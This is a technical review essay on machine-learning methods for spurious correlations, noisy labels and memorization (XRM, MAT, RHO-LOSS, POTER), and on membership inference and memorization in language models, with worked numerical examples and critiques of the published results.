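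XRM assumes that the feature its twins rely on is the spurious one. Suppose the twins use only colour. XRM marks their mistakes, which are exactly the digits whose colour doesn't match the label. Colour therefore matches the label in every unmarked digit and in no marked one, so it looks completely unreliable. Shape matches the label in 75% of both groups, so it looks stable. XRM would mark the same digits if colour were the core feature. MAT makes the same assumption when it divides out whatever its reference model has learned.

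The cost of a wrong assumption is probably higher than XRM's results suggest. When shape and colour point to different labels, a classifier has to follow one of them. If it follows shape in a fraction w of those images, its test accuracy in the first two versions is

- 0.10 + 0.65w if shape is the core feature
- 0.85 − 0.75w if colour is the core feature

We can therefore predict each accuracy from the other, and the table does this for both sets of experiments. EIIL is an earlier method that infers groups from an ERM network's predictions.

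| Experiment | Accuracy if shape is core | Accuracy if colour is core | Second accuracy, predicted from the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% | 80% |
| Lin and colleagues, LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% | 72% |
| Lin and colleagues, EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% | 19% |
| Pezeshki and colleagues, ERM | 37% | 85% | 54% |
| Pezeshki and colleagues, XRM with GroupDRO | 71% | 57% | 15% |

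The results by Lin and colleagues fit the formula closely, but those by Pezeshki and colleagues don't. A classifier that reaches 71% when shape is the core feature should get only about 15% when colour is, but Pezeshki and colleagues report 57%. No single classifier could produce both results, so something besides the pooled training data must have differed between the two versions, perhaps the way the researchers chose the settings.

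The algorithm can resolve the ambiguity if it knows which collection each image came from, because it can then check which of the two features matches the label equally often in both collections. With this information, invariant risk minimization, which looks for a predictor that is optimal in every collection, reached 66.4% and 84.7% in the two cases. Lin and colleagues' method infers the collections from side information that is often easy to obtain, such as the time or place of recording.

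### Wrong labels

Even when the twins rely on the shortcut, wrong labels can outnumber the exceptions among their mistakes. Suppose somebody changed 10% of the labels in Waterbirds at random, and the twins classified images by background alone. Their mistakes would include 216 correctly labelled minority images and about 456 mislabelled majority images, so about two-thirds of the mistakes would come from wrong labels.

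Knowing the true backgrounds wouldn't solve this. The group labeled "waterbird" with a land background would contain about 50 waterbirds and 350 mislabeled landbirds. A method that emphasizes this group would mostly teach the network to call landbirds waterbirds.

Wrong labels don't always do this much damage. In ColoredMNIST, when shape is the core feature, up to 25% of the labels are wrong by design, and XRM still works well. This is probably because the colours follow the given labels even when those are wrong, so a mislabelled digit is no more likely than any other to contradict its colour.

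In theory, MAT might handle random label errors fairly well. Suppose 10% of the photographs of cows and camels are exceptions and 10% of all labels are wrong. The background then matches the given label in 82% of cases, and the calibration matrix reflects this because it uses the same labels. For a clear photograph of a camel on sand, an ideal network gives odds of 9 to 1 for "camel". Dividing by the background's odds of 4.6 to 1 leaves about 2 to 1, so the answer is still right. With two equally common classes, clear photographs and an exact shift, the answer stays right at any random error rate below 50%.

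But the remaining margin is small, and the calculation assumes unlimited data. The first step of training also becomes less effective, because correctly labelled exceptions and mislabelled majority photographs each make up 9% of the data and their gradients on the animal weight cancel. Almost all the progress comes from the ordinary majority photographs, whose gradients the shift has weakened. Bayat and colleagues did not test MAT with added label noise.

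They did study noisy targets in a small regression problem. When the example-specific features were weak, the model learned the true curve and used those features to memorize the noise, which barely hurt its predictions on new data. When the features were stronger, it learned the curve only partly. Without them, it had to bend the whole curve to fit the noise and failed on new data. Memorizing a wrong label can therefore be harmless if it leaves the general rule intact. MAT requires a larger margin on a mislabelled majority example than ERM does, which means either more memorization or more damage to the rule.

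### Skipping examples that a held-out model cannot predict

Other researchers have used held-out mistakes in the opposite way. Pezeshki and colleagues mention CrossSplit, which treats confident held-out mistakes as evidence of wrong labels. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) introduced RHO-LOSS, which skips examples that a held-out model cannot predict. They wanted to speed up training on large web datasets, where many labels are wrong.

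At each step, RHO-LOSS draws a large batch of examples and trains only on those with the highest score:

score = loss under the current network − loss under a model trained on separate data

The score estimates how much training on an example would reduce the network's loss on the separate data. By Bayes' rule, this reduction equals the example's current loss minus its loss after the network has also learned the separate data. Mindermann and colleagues approximate the second loss with a small model trained only on the separate data, so they need to compute it just once per example.

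An example the network has already learned has a low current loss and thus a low score. A mislabelled example has a high loss under both models, so its score is low too. By contrast, selecting by current loss alone picked mostly examples with corrupted labels in Mindermann and colleagues' controlled experiments.

On Clothing-1M, about a million clothing pictures from the web with noisy labels, RHO-LOSS needed 18 times fewer training steps than ordinary shuffling to reach the same accuracy, and its final accuracy was 2% higher. The small model had only 62% accuracy, and all 40 runs of each of five network types used the same copy. The step count leaves out the extra computation that *No Train No Gain* (2023) lists: training the small model, scoring the whole training set with it, and scoring every large batch with the current network.

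With cows and camels, RHO-LOSS would skip the very examples that MAT emphasizes. Suppose the small model relies on the background:

| Photograph | Probability of its label, current network | Probability of its label, small model | RHO-LOSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 90% | 98% | 0.09 |
| Cow on sand | 10% | 2% | −1.61 |
| Camel on sand with the label "cow" | 10% | 2% | −1.61 |

RHO-LOSS correctly skips the mislabelled camel, but it also skips the cow on sand, which the model should learn from. MAT makes the opposite error. It gives the mislabelled camel a high loss at the start of training, because its initial loss is the calibrated held-out loss that RHO-LOSS subtracts.

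The two methods also have different goals. RHO-LOSS tries to lower the average loss on data like the separate set, and if the shortcut fails on only a few percent of that set, those examples have little effect on the average. A separate set with balanced groups should change the result, because the small model could then learn to recognize the animal and would classify the cow on sand correctly. But balancing the set would require group labels.

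Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *LiLAW*, use validation data to set how much weight hard examples get. Each example's weight depends on the probability of its label, the highest probability of any class, and three numbers that the method adjusts after every training step to lower the loss on a validation batch. The validation labels may be noisy too. Moturu and colleagues report higher accuracy on general and medical images, especially when many labels are wrong.

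But their formula allows only mild adjustments. When the network gives an example's label almost no probability, the example's weight is always about 1.6, whatever the three numbers are. When the label gets nearly all the probability, the weight can range from 1 to 2.5. The first example therefore counts between 0.64 and 1.6 times as much as the second. By comparison, MAT's ratio in the worked example is 6.6 at the start of training. A validation set with the same mixture as the training set would also mostly reward average accuracy, so it gives little reason to favour the exceptions.

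### Does calibration separate rare from mislabelled examples?

Methods that search for wrong labels may make the opposite mistake and throw out valid but unusual examples. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, tested whether calibration helps. They used 19 text and tabular datasets whose noisy labels came from simple rules, such as labeling any film review that contains "pleasant" as positive. They scored each example with one of four detectors, two of which use held-out predictions, then removed the least trusted examples and trained a linear classifier on the rest.

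Without calibration, the detectors removed examples of rare classes faster than other examples. Calibration made the removal rates about equal and significantly lowered the final classifiers' test loss for all four detectors. A few dozen examples were enough to start improving the results. Calibrating on clean labels worked best, but calibrating on noisy ones was generally no worse than not calibrating. This is mildly encouraging for MAT, because its calibration matrix also comes from labels that may be wrong.

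But these experiments concern rare classes, not groups for which a shortcut fails. If 10% of animals on sand are cows, a model that gives every animal on sand a 10% probability of being a cow is perfectly calibrated, yet it still gives every cow on sand a low probability of being a cow. Calibration can correct a general bias against a rare class, but it cannot separate a cow on sand from a camel mislabeled as a cow if the model uses only the background.

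### Comparing images instead of predictions

Jo and colleagues use a method called POTER to address shortcuts and wrong labels together. It checks whether an image resembles trusted images with the same label, rather than whether a model predicts that label. It needs a validation set with correct class and group labels.

1. Build a reference set from the validation images, giving most or all of the weight to the minority groups.
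2. For each class, find the cheapest way to move the training images onto the reference images. The cost of moving one image onto another is the squared distance between their features in a pretrained network. This is an optimal transport problem.
3. Work out how much the total cost would change if each training image counted slightly more. Call this number fᵢ. It is low for images that resemble the reference set.
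4. Train once with ordinary ERM, giving each image a weight proportional to exp(−fᵢ/τ), where τ controls how strongly the weights differ.

For example, POTER compares a landbird mislabeled as a waterbird to real waterbirds on land. The landbird's features are far from theirs, so it gets a low weight. A typical waterbird on water also gets a low weight, because its background differs. On Waterbirds without added noise, POTER gave the two minority groups average weights of 6.3 and 10.2, where equal weighting is 1.

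Jo and colleagues then randomly changed some training labels. KNN-RAD, one of their baselines, uses similar examples to correct labels before retraining the last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

| Dataset and method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, GroupDRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| Waterbirds, AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| Waterbirds, KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
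| Waterbirds, POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |
| CelebA, GroupDRO | 89.3% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| CelebA, AFR | 80.9% | 69.4% | 67.7% | 58.8% |
| CelebA, KNN-RAD | 83.9% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 70.2% |
| CelebA, POTER | 90.4% | 87.6% | 82.8% | 78.2% |

AFR's results are the most relevant to MAT because AFR also bases its weights on held-out predictions. AFR lost almost 30 points on Waterbirds when 10% of the labels were wrong. XRM with GroupDRO would probably do worse with wrong labels too, since GroupDRO lost 18 points on Waterbirds even with group labels for every training image.

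Wrong labels can also be concentrated in the minority groups. When Jo and colleagues changed 60% of the labels in those groups and none elsewhere, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy fell to 7.5% on Waterbirds, while POTER reached 78.3%. At that noise level, most of an image's neighbours from the same group have the wrong label, so correcting labels by similarity makes more of them wrong.

POTER's advantage depends on its clean validation set, which provides information that no analysis of the noisy training data could. DFR and ProME can instead use those clean images to refit a network's last layer. The main noise comparison doesn't include this approach, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from optimal transport.

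### Combinations that never occur in training

If the training set contains no cows on sand, there are no held-out mistakes on them to find. Reweighting cannot help either, because there are no such examples to upweight.

Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this case with photographs of a robot arm holding a coloured object. The task was to name the object's shape. Each shape appeared in only two to five of the six colours during training, but in all six at test time. The table gives the average accuracy over all combinations of shape and colour. LC ran without its blended images.

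| | 2 colours per shape | 3 colours | 4 colours | 5 colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of combinations seen in training | 33.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| ERM | 31.9% | 47.7% | 71.9% | 83.1% |
| GroupDRO | 31.2% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 82.2% |
| JTT | 31.9% | 48.9% | 67.8% | 83.3% |
| LC | 31.3% | 45.0% | 61.7% | 94.6% |
| uLA | 59.6% | 80.5% | 91.1% | 98.1% |

ERM's accuracy is close to the share of combinations it has seen, which suggests that it classifies those correctly and gets nearly all the others wrong. GroupDRO and JTT do no better. LC improves on ERM only with five colours per shape. If uLA gets every seen combination right, its accuracy on the unseen ones is about 39% with two colours per shape and 88% with five.

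A logit shift could in principle help here, although reweighting cannot. If the training set has no blue cubes, a network trained with ERM learns that blue objects are never cubes. A shift based on the true colour adds a very large negative term to the "cube" logit on every blue photograph. The network can then reach a low loss without learning to rule out blue cubes, and removing the shift at test time makes "cube" a possible answer again.

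But uLA's biased classifier identified the colour too poorly for this, and its improvement came from self-supervised pretraining instead. MAT has no comparable test. XRM would also have to infer the colour from its twins' mistakes, and the mistakes that would show it most clearly are on combinations missing from the data.

### Several shortcuts at once

Real data can contain more than one shortcut. The best evidence that MAT can handle this is the simulation with two spurious features, in which MAT reached nearly perfect accuracy in every group. But the description of the simulation is inconsistent. Bayat and colleagues count four groups in each class, which would require two separate spurious attributes. Their formula, however, derives both features from a single attribute, so both are noisy measurements of the same thing. If the formula is right, the simulation tests one stronger shortcut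 rather than two different ones.

Different shortcuts are harder to remove. Suppose 90% of the cows wear an ear tag and 10% of the camels do, regardless of background, and the tag is as easy to learn as the background. If the reference model uses only the background, an exact shift removes only the background. The initial growth rates of the weights, calculated as before, are:

| Training | Animal | Background | Ear tag |
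|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| MAT with a background shift | 0.18 | 0 | 0.72 |

The weight for the tag still grows four times as fast as the weight for the animal, so the network would rely on one shortcut instead of two.

A reference model that uses both shortcuts would be better, but MAT's low temperatures could discard much of what it has learned. The true odds between the two animals are even when the background and the tag disagree, and 81 to 1 when both point to "cow". Suppose the model relies slightly more on the background. Its top class then always follows the background, so if the held-out predictions are one-hot, the shift is 9 to 1 in every case, regardless of the tag.

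Work on other methods suggests that this happens in practice. According to the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), Li and colleagues (2023) showed that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increases its reliance on others. The survey adds that the problem is harder when the shortcuts are unknown, the situation XRM and MAT are meant for.

If one kept running XRM to find and remove more shortcuts until the mistakes disappeared, one would at some point remove the animal too, because each round removes whatever feature is then easiest to learn. By Lin and colleagues' argument, one cannot tell from the training data alone when to stop.

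## Does it reduce memorization, and does it work for language models?

Accuracy on minority groups, dependence on single training examples and leakage of training data need separate measurements. A classifier can label new photographs of cows on sand correctly and still depend heavily on individual photographs of them in its training set. Even if that dependence falls, it can still be possible to tell which photographs the classifier was trained on. For MAT, Bayat and colleagues measured accuracy and dependence but not leakage.

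### Why a larger margin doesn't rule out memorization

In the worked example, MAT requires a margin of 6.48 for a cow on sand, while ERM requires 4.60. The loss depends only on the total margin, so the network can reach the required margin by using the animal, the pebbles or both.

The earlier linear model, with 900 majority examples and 100 exceptions, shows what this means in numbers. Suppose again that training finds the smallest parameters that give every training label a probability of 99%, with MAT's shift included. Dropping one of 1,000 photographs hardly changes the weights on the animal and the background. We can therefore compare the network's own score for a cow on sand with and without that photograph in the training set:

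| Cow on sand | ERM | MAT |
|---|---|---|
| Margin with the photograph in the training set | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| Margin without it | −1.3 | 0.5 |
| Difference, from memorized noise | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Probability of "cow" with the photograph in the training set | 99% | 99.8% |
| Probability of "cow" without it | 22% | 61% |
| Drop in probability | 77 points | 39 points |

MAT classifies the new cow correctly and ERM doesn't. The drop in probability, which is Bayat and colleagues' version of the memorization score, is half as large under MAT. But the memorized noise adds slightly more to the margin under MAT than under ERM, so anyone who can see the network's confidence could probably still tell whether the photograph was in the training set.

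The linear model is only a rough guide, but it shows that MAT can improve accuracy and lower the memorization score without making the model store less about each exception.

### Self-influence on Waterbirds

Measuring self-influence directly takes too many training runs, so Bayat and colleagues used an approximation, which Park and colleagues introduced in *TRAK* (2023). It works on networks that have trained on all the data:

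1. For each training image, compute the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct label. Then compute the gradient of the log-odds with respect to all the network's weights.
2. Compress each gradient, which has millions of entries, into a much shorter vector φ by a random projection.
3. Treat the network as a linear classifier with φ as its input. For such classifiers, a standard formula approximates the effect of removing one example.
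4. Average the results over several trained copies or saved versions of the network.

Leaving aside the averaging, the effect of an image on itself is

self-influence ≈ (1 − p) × φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ

where the matrix Φ contains the vectors of all the training images. The second factor is large if few other images have a similar vector, as with a picture that has unusual details. The first is large if the network still fits the image poorly.

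Under ERM, the minority groups had higher scores than the majority groups. Under MAT, the scores were lower overall and had similar distributions in all groups. GroupDRO lowered the scores somewhat, mainly for waterbirds on land, but less than MAT did.

This is consistent with MAT making a network depend less on single examples, but it comes from only one dataset and one approximation. As Park and colleagues acknowledge, TRAK is only as accurate as the linear approximation behind it. Its scores also estimate changes in log-odds, so they aren't on the same scale as Feldman's memorization scores, which lie between 0 and 1.

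The factor 1 − p is a more specific problem. If a network fits an image with near certainty, the score is close to zero, even if the network relies entirely on memorized details. MAT's larger margins could lower the minority scores in this way. In the worked example, without the shift (as at test time), 1 − p for a cow on sand is 0.01 under ERM and 0.0015 under MAT, which alone would divide the score by more than six. For a cow on grass, 1 − p would rise to 0.06, which would multiply the score by six. Both changes would make the groups' scores more alike. They wouldn't explain why the scores fell in all groups, so MAT's effect may be partly real.

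### Can an attacker tell what was in the training set?

A membership inference attack tries to find out whether a network trained on a given example. This matters for a medical dataset, for instance, where being in the training set may reveal a diagnosis. Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, ran such attacks separately on each group of the standard benchmarks. (This Zhang is not the one who worked with Feldman.)

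They used an attack called LiRA. The attacker trains a set of "shadow" networks, each on a random half of the data, so that about half of them have trained on any given example. The attacker then fits one bell curve to the log-odds from the networks that trained on the example and another to those from the networks that didn't. Finally, the attacker checks which curve better matches the log-odds from the network under attack.

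The table gives the share of training examples that the attack correctly identified while wrongly flagging 0.1% of examples outside the training set. On Waterbirds it wrongly flagged about 3%, because the minority groups are too small for a stricter test. Random guessing would correctly identify 0.1% of training examples, or about 3% on Waterbirds.

| Dataset and group | ERM | GroupDRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
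| Waterbirds, majority | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Waterbirds, minority | 30.9% | 31.1% | 33.2% |
| CelebA, majority | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| CelebA, minority | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| MultiNLI, majority | 5.9% | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| MultiNLI, minority | 8.3% | 9.1% | 7.8% |
| CivilComments, majority | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CivilComments, minority | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

On Waterbirds, the attack did no better than guessing on the majority group but ten times better than guessing on the minority group. GroupDRO and DFR hardly changed this, although they raised worst-group test accuracy from 34% to 78% on Waterbirds and from 43% to at least 84% on CelebA. The attacker's shadow networks were all trained with ERM, even in the attacks on GroupDRO and DFR, so the attacks on those two methods might have worked better with shadow networks trained the same way as the target.

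Zhang and colleagues also used the distance between the two bell curves as a memorization score. On Waterbirds, DFR's scores were nearly identical to ERM's, which is unsurprising because DFR retrains only the last layer. Feldman and Zhang's last-layer shortcut failed for the same reason. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the shortcut gave 38 training pictures a memorization score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network.

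GroupDRO's scores were similar to ERM's in the majority groups but higher in the minority groups. This contradicts the TRAK result, in which GroupDRO lowered self-influence for waterbirds on land. The factor 1 − p in the TRAK score may explain the conflict. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, GroupDRO raised worst-group training accuracy on Waterbirds from 50% to 94%, so 1 − p must have fallen sharply for many minority images. A smaller 1 − p lowers the TRAK score even if the network depends on those images as much as before.

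The bell-curve score is the more direct measurement, because it uses networks that actually trained without the example. But each network trained on only about 28 waterbirds on land, and the paper is inconsistent about whether there were five or 32 GroupDRO networks. Five would be very few for estimating two bell curves per image.

### Why better accuracy doesn't stop the attack

On CelebA, GroupDRO reduced the gap between training and test accuracy in the worst group from 20.2 to 5.7 points. Feldman showed that the mean memorization score equals this gap, so the network memorized far fewer labels in that group, but the attack succeeded just as often.

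The attack can work even on an example that the network classifies correctly without training on it. Suppose a network gives a portrait's correct label a probability of 90% without training on the portrait and 99.9% after training on it. Its top choice is correct both times, so Feldman's score is zero. But the log-odds rise from 2.2 to 6.9, which an attacker can detect.

Zhang and colleagues did not test MAT. They expect other methods that resample or reweight examples to have the same weakness as GroupDRO and DFR. MAT shifts logits instead, but the memorized part of the margin in the linear model was about the same under MAT (6.0) as under ERM (5.9), so that result gives no reason to expect better privacy from MAT.

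The difference between groups also depends on the task. In a dataset of satellite images with 62 kinds of land use, Zhang and colleagues found that minority groups were no more exposed to the attack than other groups. When they merged the 62 classes into four, a gap appeared because the attack identified fewer examples in most groups but still identified about 6% in one minority group.

Differentially private training gives a formal privacy guarantee by limiting each example's effect on the gradient and adding random noise. On CelebA, a strict setting reduced the attack's success on the most exposed group but gave the lowest accuracy. On Waterbirds, none of the settings clearly changed the attack's success. The Waterbirds networks had to start from random weights because the usual pretraining data overlap with the Waterbirds images, which would have invalidated the guarantee.

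### Is less memorization desirable?

Privacy aside, it isn't obvious that a network should memorize as little as possible. In Bayat and colleagues' regression experiment with noisy targets, memorization was harmless when the example-specific features were weak and harmful when they were stronger. Without such features, the result was catastrophic. All three models fit the data almost perfectly, so training loss can't distinguish them, and their quality doesn't rise or fall steadily with the ability to memorize. Bayat and colleagues add that early stopping can usually prevent the catastrophic case.

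They describe the harmless case as memorization that benefits generalization. The model does better than the one with no example-specific features, but memorizing the noise doesn't itself give it any information about new data. Feldman and Zhang have stronger evidence of a benefit. They looked for pairs of training and test pictures with the same label where the network memorized the training picture (a memorization score of at least 0.25) and including it in training raised accuracy on the test picture by at least 15 percentage points.

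| Dataset | Pairs | Test pictures in these pairs | Of these, pictures that depend on a single training picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 35 | 33 | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 1,298 |

They then removed all the training pictures in the CIFAR-100 pairs and retrained the network 100 times. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5% on the whole test set, but from 72.1% to 45.4% on the 888 test pictures in the pairs. Those pictures account for 2.4 of the 2.5 points lost overall. The removed pictures therefore helped almost only with a few similar pictures, as Feldman's theory of rare kinds of example predicts.

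Some of this benefit comes from flaws in the datasets. Almost all the pairs with effects above 40 points were near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and such close matches wouldn't be available in real use. But more than 80% of the effects were below 40 points, and most of those pairs showed different scenes that looked alike.

Feldman and Zhang conclude that limiting a network's ability to memorize will hurt under-represented groups most, because those groups have the fewest similar examples to learn from. A method meant to help these groups could therefore harm them if it suppresses memorization in general.

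MAT doesn't limit a network's ability to memorize. Ideally, the network no longer needs to memorize cows on sand but can still memorize a rare breed. Self-influence averaged over a whole group doesn't show which of these the network has stopped memorizing.

### A language-model method with the same name

A language model can generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It may reproduce text from its training data, which leaks more than membership. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues propose a training method for language models that they also call memorization-aware training.

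They start from a new measure of memorization. A model may complete "1, 2, 3, 4" correctly without having memorized that particular string, so a low loss on a training string doesn't prove much. They compare the string's loss in training with the lowest loss it ever reaches in a training run that leaves it out:

contextual memorization = (lowest held-out loss − training loss) / lowest held-out loss

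If the lowest held-out loss is 0.5 and the training loss has fallen to 0.2, the score is 0.6. While the training loss is above 0.5, the score is zero, because the model could have done as well by learning from other strings. The usual memorization score instead compares the two training runs at the same point in training. Held-out loss often falls and then rises as the model overfits, so using its lowest value is a stricter standard.

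Retraining without each string would again take too long, so Ghosh and colleagues estimate a training string's held-out loss from test strings that are about as frequent. Most of their experiments use artificial languages that they generate from grammars, so they know how likely each string is.

Their method repeats three steps in every epoch:

1. Find the share of test strings whose loss has risen since the previous epoch. Call it x.
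2. Leave out the fraction x of training strings with the lowest training loss.
3. Bring a string back later if its loss rises again.

A variant called MAT\* applies the new measure directly by leaving out any training string whose loss falls below the estimated lowest held-out loss. MAT\* keeps test losses stable for both common and rare strings, while the simpler method does so mainly for common ones. Ghosh and colleagues consider MAT\* less practical because the held-out losses require more computation.

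On the artificial languages, the simpler method lowered contextual memorization, made the losses on different test strings more equal and used fewer training strings. Its average test loss was similar to or lower than that of ordinary training. In Ghosh and colleagues' comparison on one language, both versions also did better than a pruning approach from earlier work, which keeps a fixed third of the data based on a reference model's loss.

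Using the test set to choose x is questionable because the result is then measured on the same strings. When Ghosh and colleagues used a separate validation set, memorization was about as low or lower, though the test losses were slightly less equal.

The evidence on natural language is weaker. The experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on six collections of text: Shakespeare, and web pages in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Bengali. Losses became more equal in all six, but average test loss improved only on Shakespeare and got marginally worse on the other five. For a developer who cares about average quality, the main benefit there is a shorter training run.

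Ghosh and colleagues also conclude that a model cannot learn a language as well as possible without memorizing some strings. At the epoch with the lowest test loss, nearly all the training strings in their less predictable language counted as memorized. But any score above zero counts, so even a tiny advantage over held-out text is enough. The result suggests that models fit their training strings slightly better than new ones, but it is weaker evidence that they store most of those strings word for word.

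### How the two methods differ

Both approaches reduce the influence of easy examples. Bayat and colleagues' MAT keeps every example and adds a fixed shift to its logits, while Ghosh and colleagues' methods temporarily leave strings out of training and don't change the logits. Ghosh and colleagues also didn't design their methods for spurious correlations, and MAT\* could make a model rely more on a shortcut.

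On cows and camels, MAT\* would train a network almost entirely on majority examples, so the network would learn the background. A network that relies on the background gives a held-out cow on sand a probability of perhaps 10%, which is a loss of 2.3. A new network starts with a loss of 0.69 on every photograph, already below 2.3, so MAT\* would leave out the cow on sand from the start. With a held-out probability of 98%, the cow on grass would stay in until its training loss fell below about 0.02. The simpler version would do the opposite because it leaves out the examples with the lowest training loss, which are the cows on grass.

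### Recitation and held-out models

Ghosh and colleagues also used a held-out comparison to examine strings that a language model reproduces. They sampled 10,000 strings that earlier researchers had listed as memorized by the open model Pythia-1B, and prompted OLMo-1B, which was trained on a different collection of text, with the beginning of each. OLMo-1B completed 52% of them with at least 90% accuracy, and did at least as well as Pythia-1B on 39%. Many were number sequences, repeated phrases or common pieces of code, which a model can continue without having seen them.

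This check is useful, but OLMo-1B is not truly held out. The strings also include a Bible passage and standard software licences, which are almost certainly in both collections, so OLMo-1B may have memorized them too. Ghosh and colleagues report that the strings contain no sensitive personal information, but one of their published examples is a licence notice with a programmer's name and email address.

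A model can also recite a text that has a low contextual score. If a passage occurs on thousands of web pages, leaving one copy out of training changes little, yet the model may still reproduce it word for word. Measuring recitation requires counting what the model reproduces, but Ghosh and colleagues evaluate their training method by contextual memorization.

### Could Bayat and colleagues' MAT work for text generation?

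No published work appears to test Bayat and colleagues' MAT on models that generate text. Their text experiments use BERT only to choose between two or three labels, and they leave large language models to future work.

One obstacle is the size of the calibration matrix. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would have 2.5 billion entries, most of them estimated from very little data.

A more serious obstacle is that most of a held-out language model's predictions are correct for good reasons. Suppose a text begins "Once upon a", and a held-out model gives "time" its true probability of 99%. At MAT's optimum with unlimited data, a network's logits are the log of the true probability minus the log of the held-out model's probability. If the held-out model also gives every other word its true probability, this difference is zero for every word, so without the shift the network would give every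 word in the vocabulary the same probability.

In the cow and camel example, the logit shift removes what the background predicts. In text generation, it would also remove grammar and common knowledge. A version for text would need a reference model that has learned only the shortcut, like Clark and colleagues' model that saw only the question type. XRM's label flipping is supposed to produce such a model without anyone naming the shortcut, but with 50,000 possible next tokens, a held-out mistake usually means only that the writer chose a different word.
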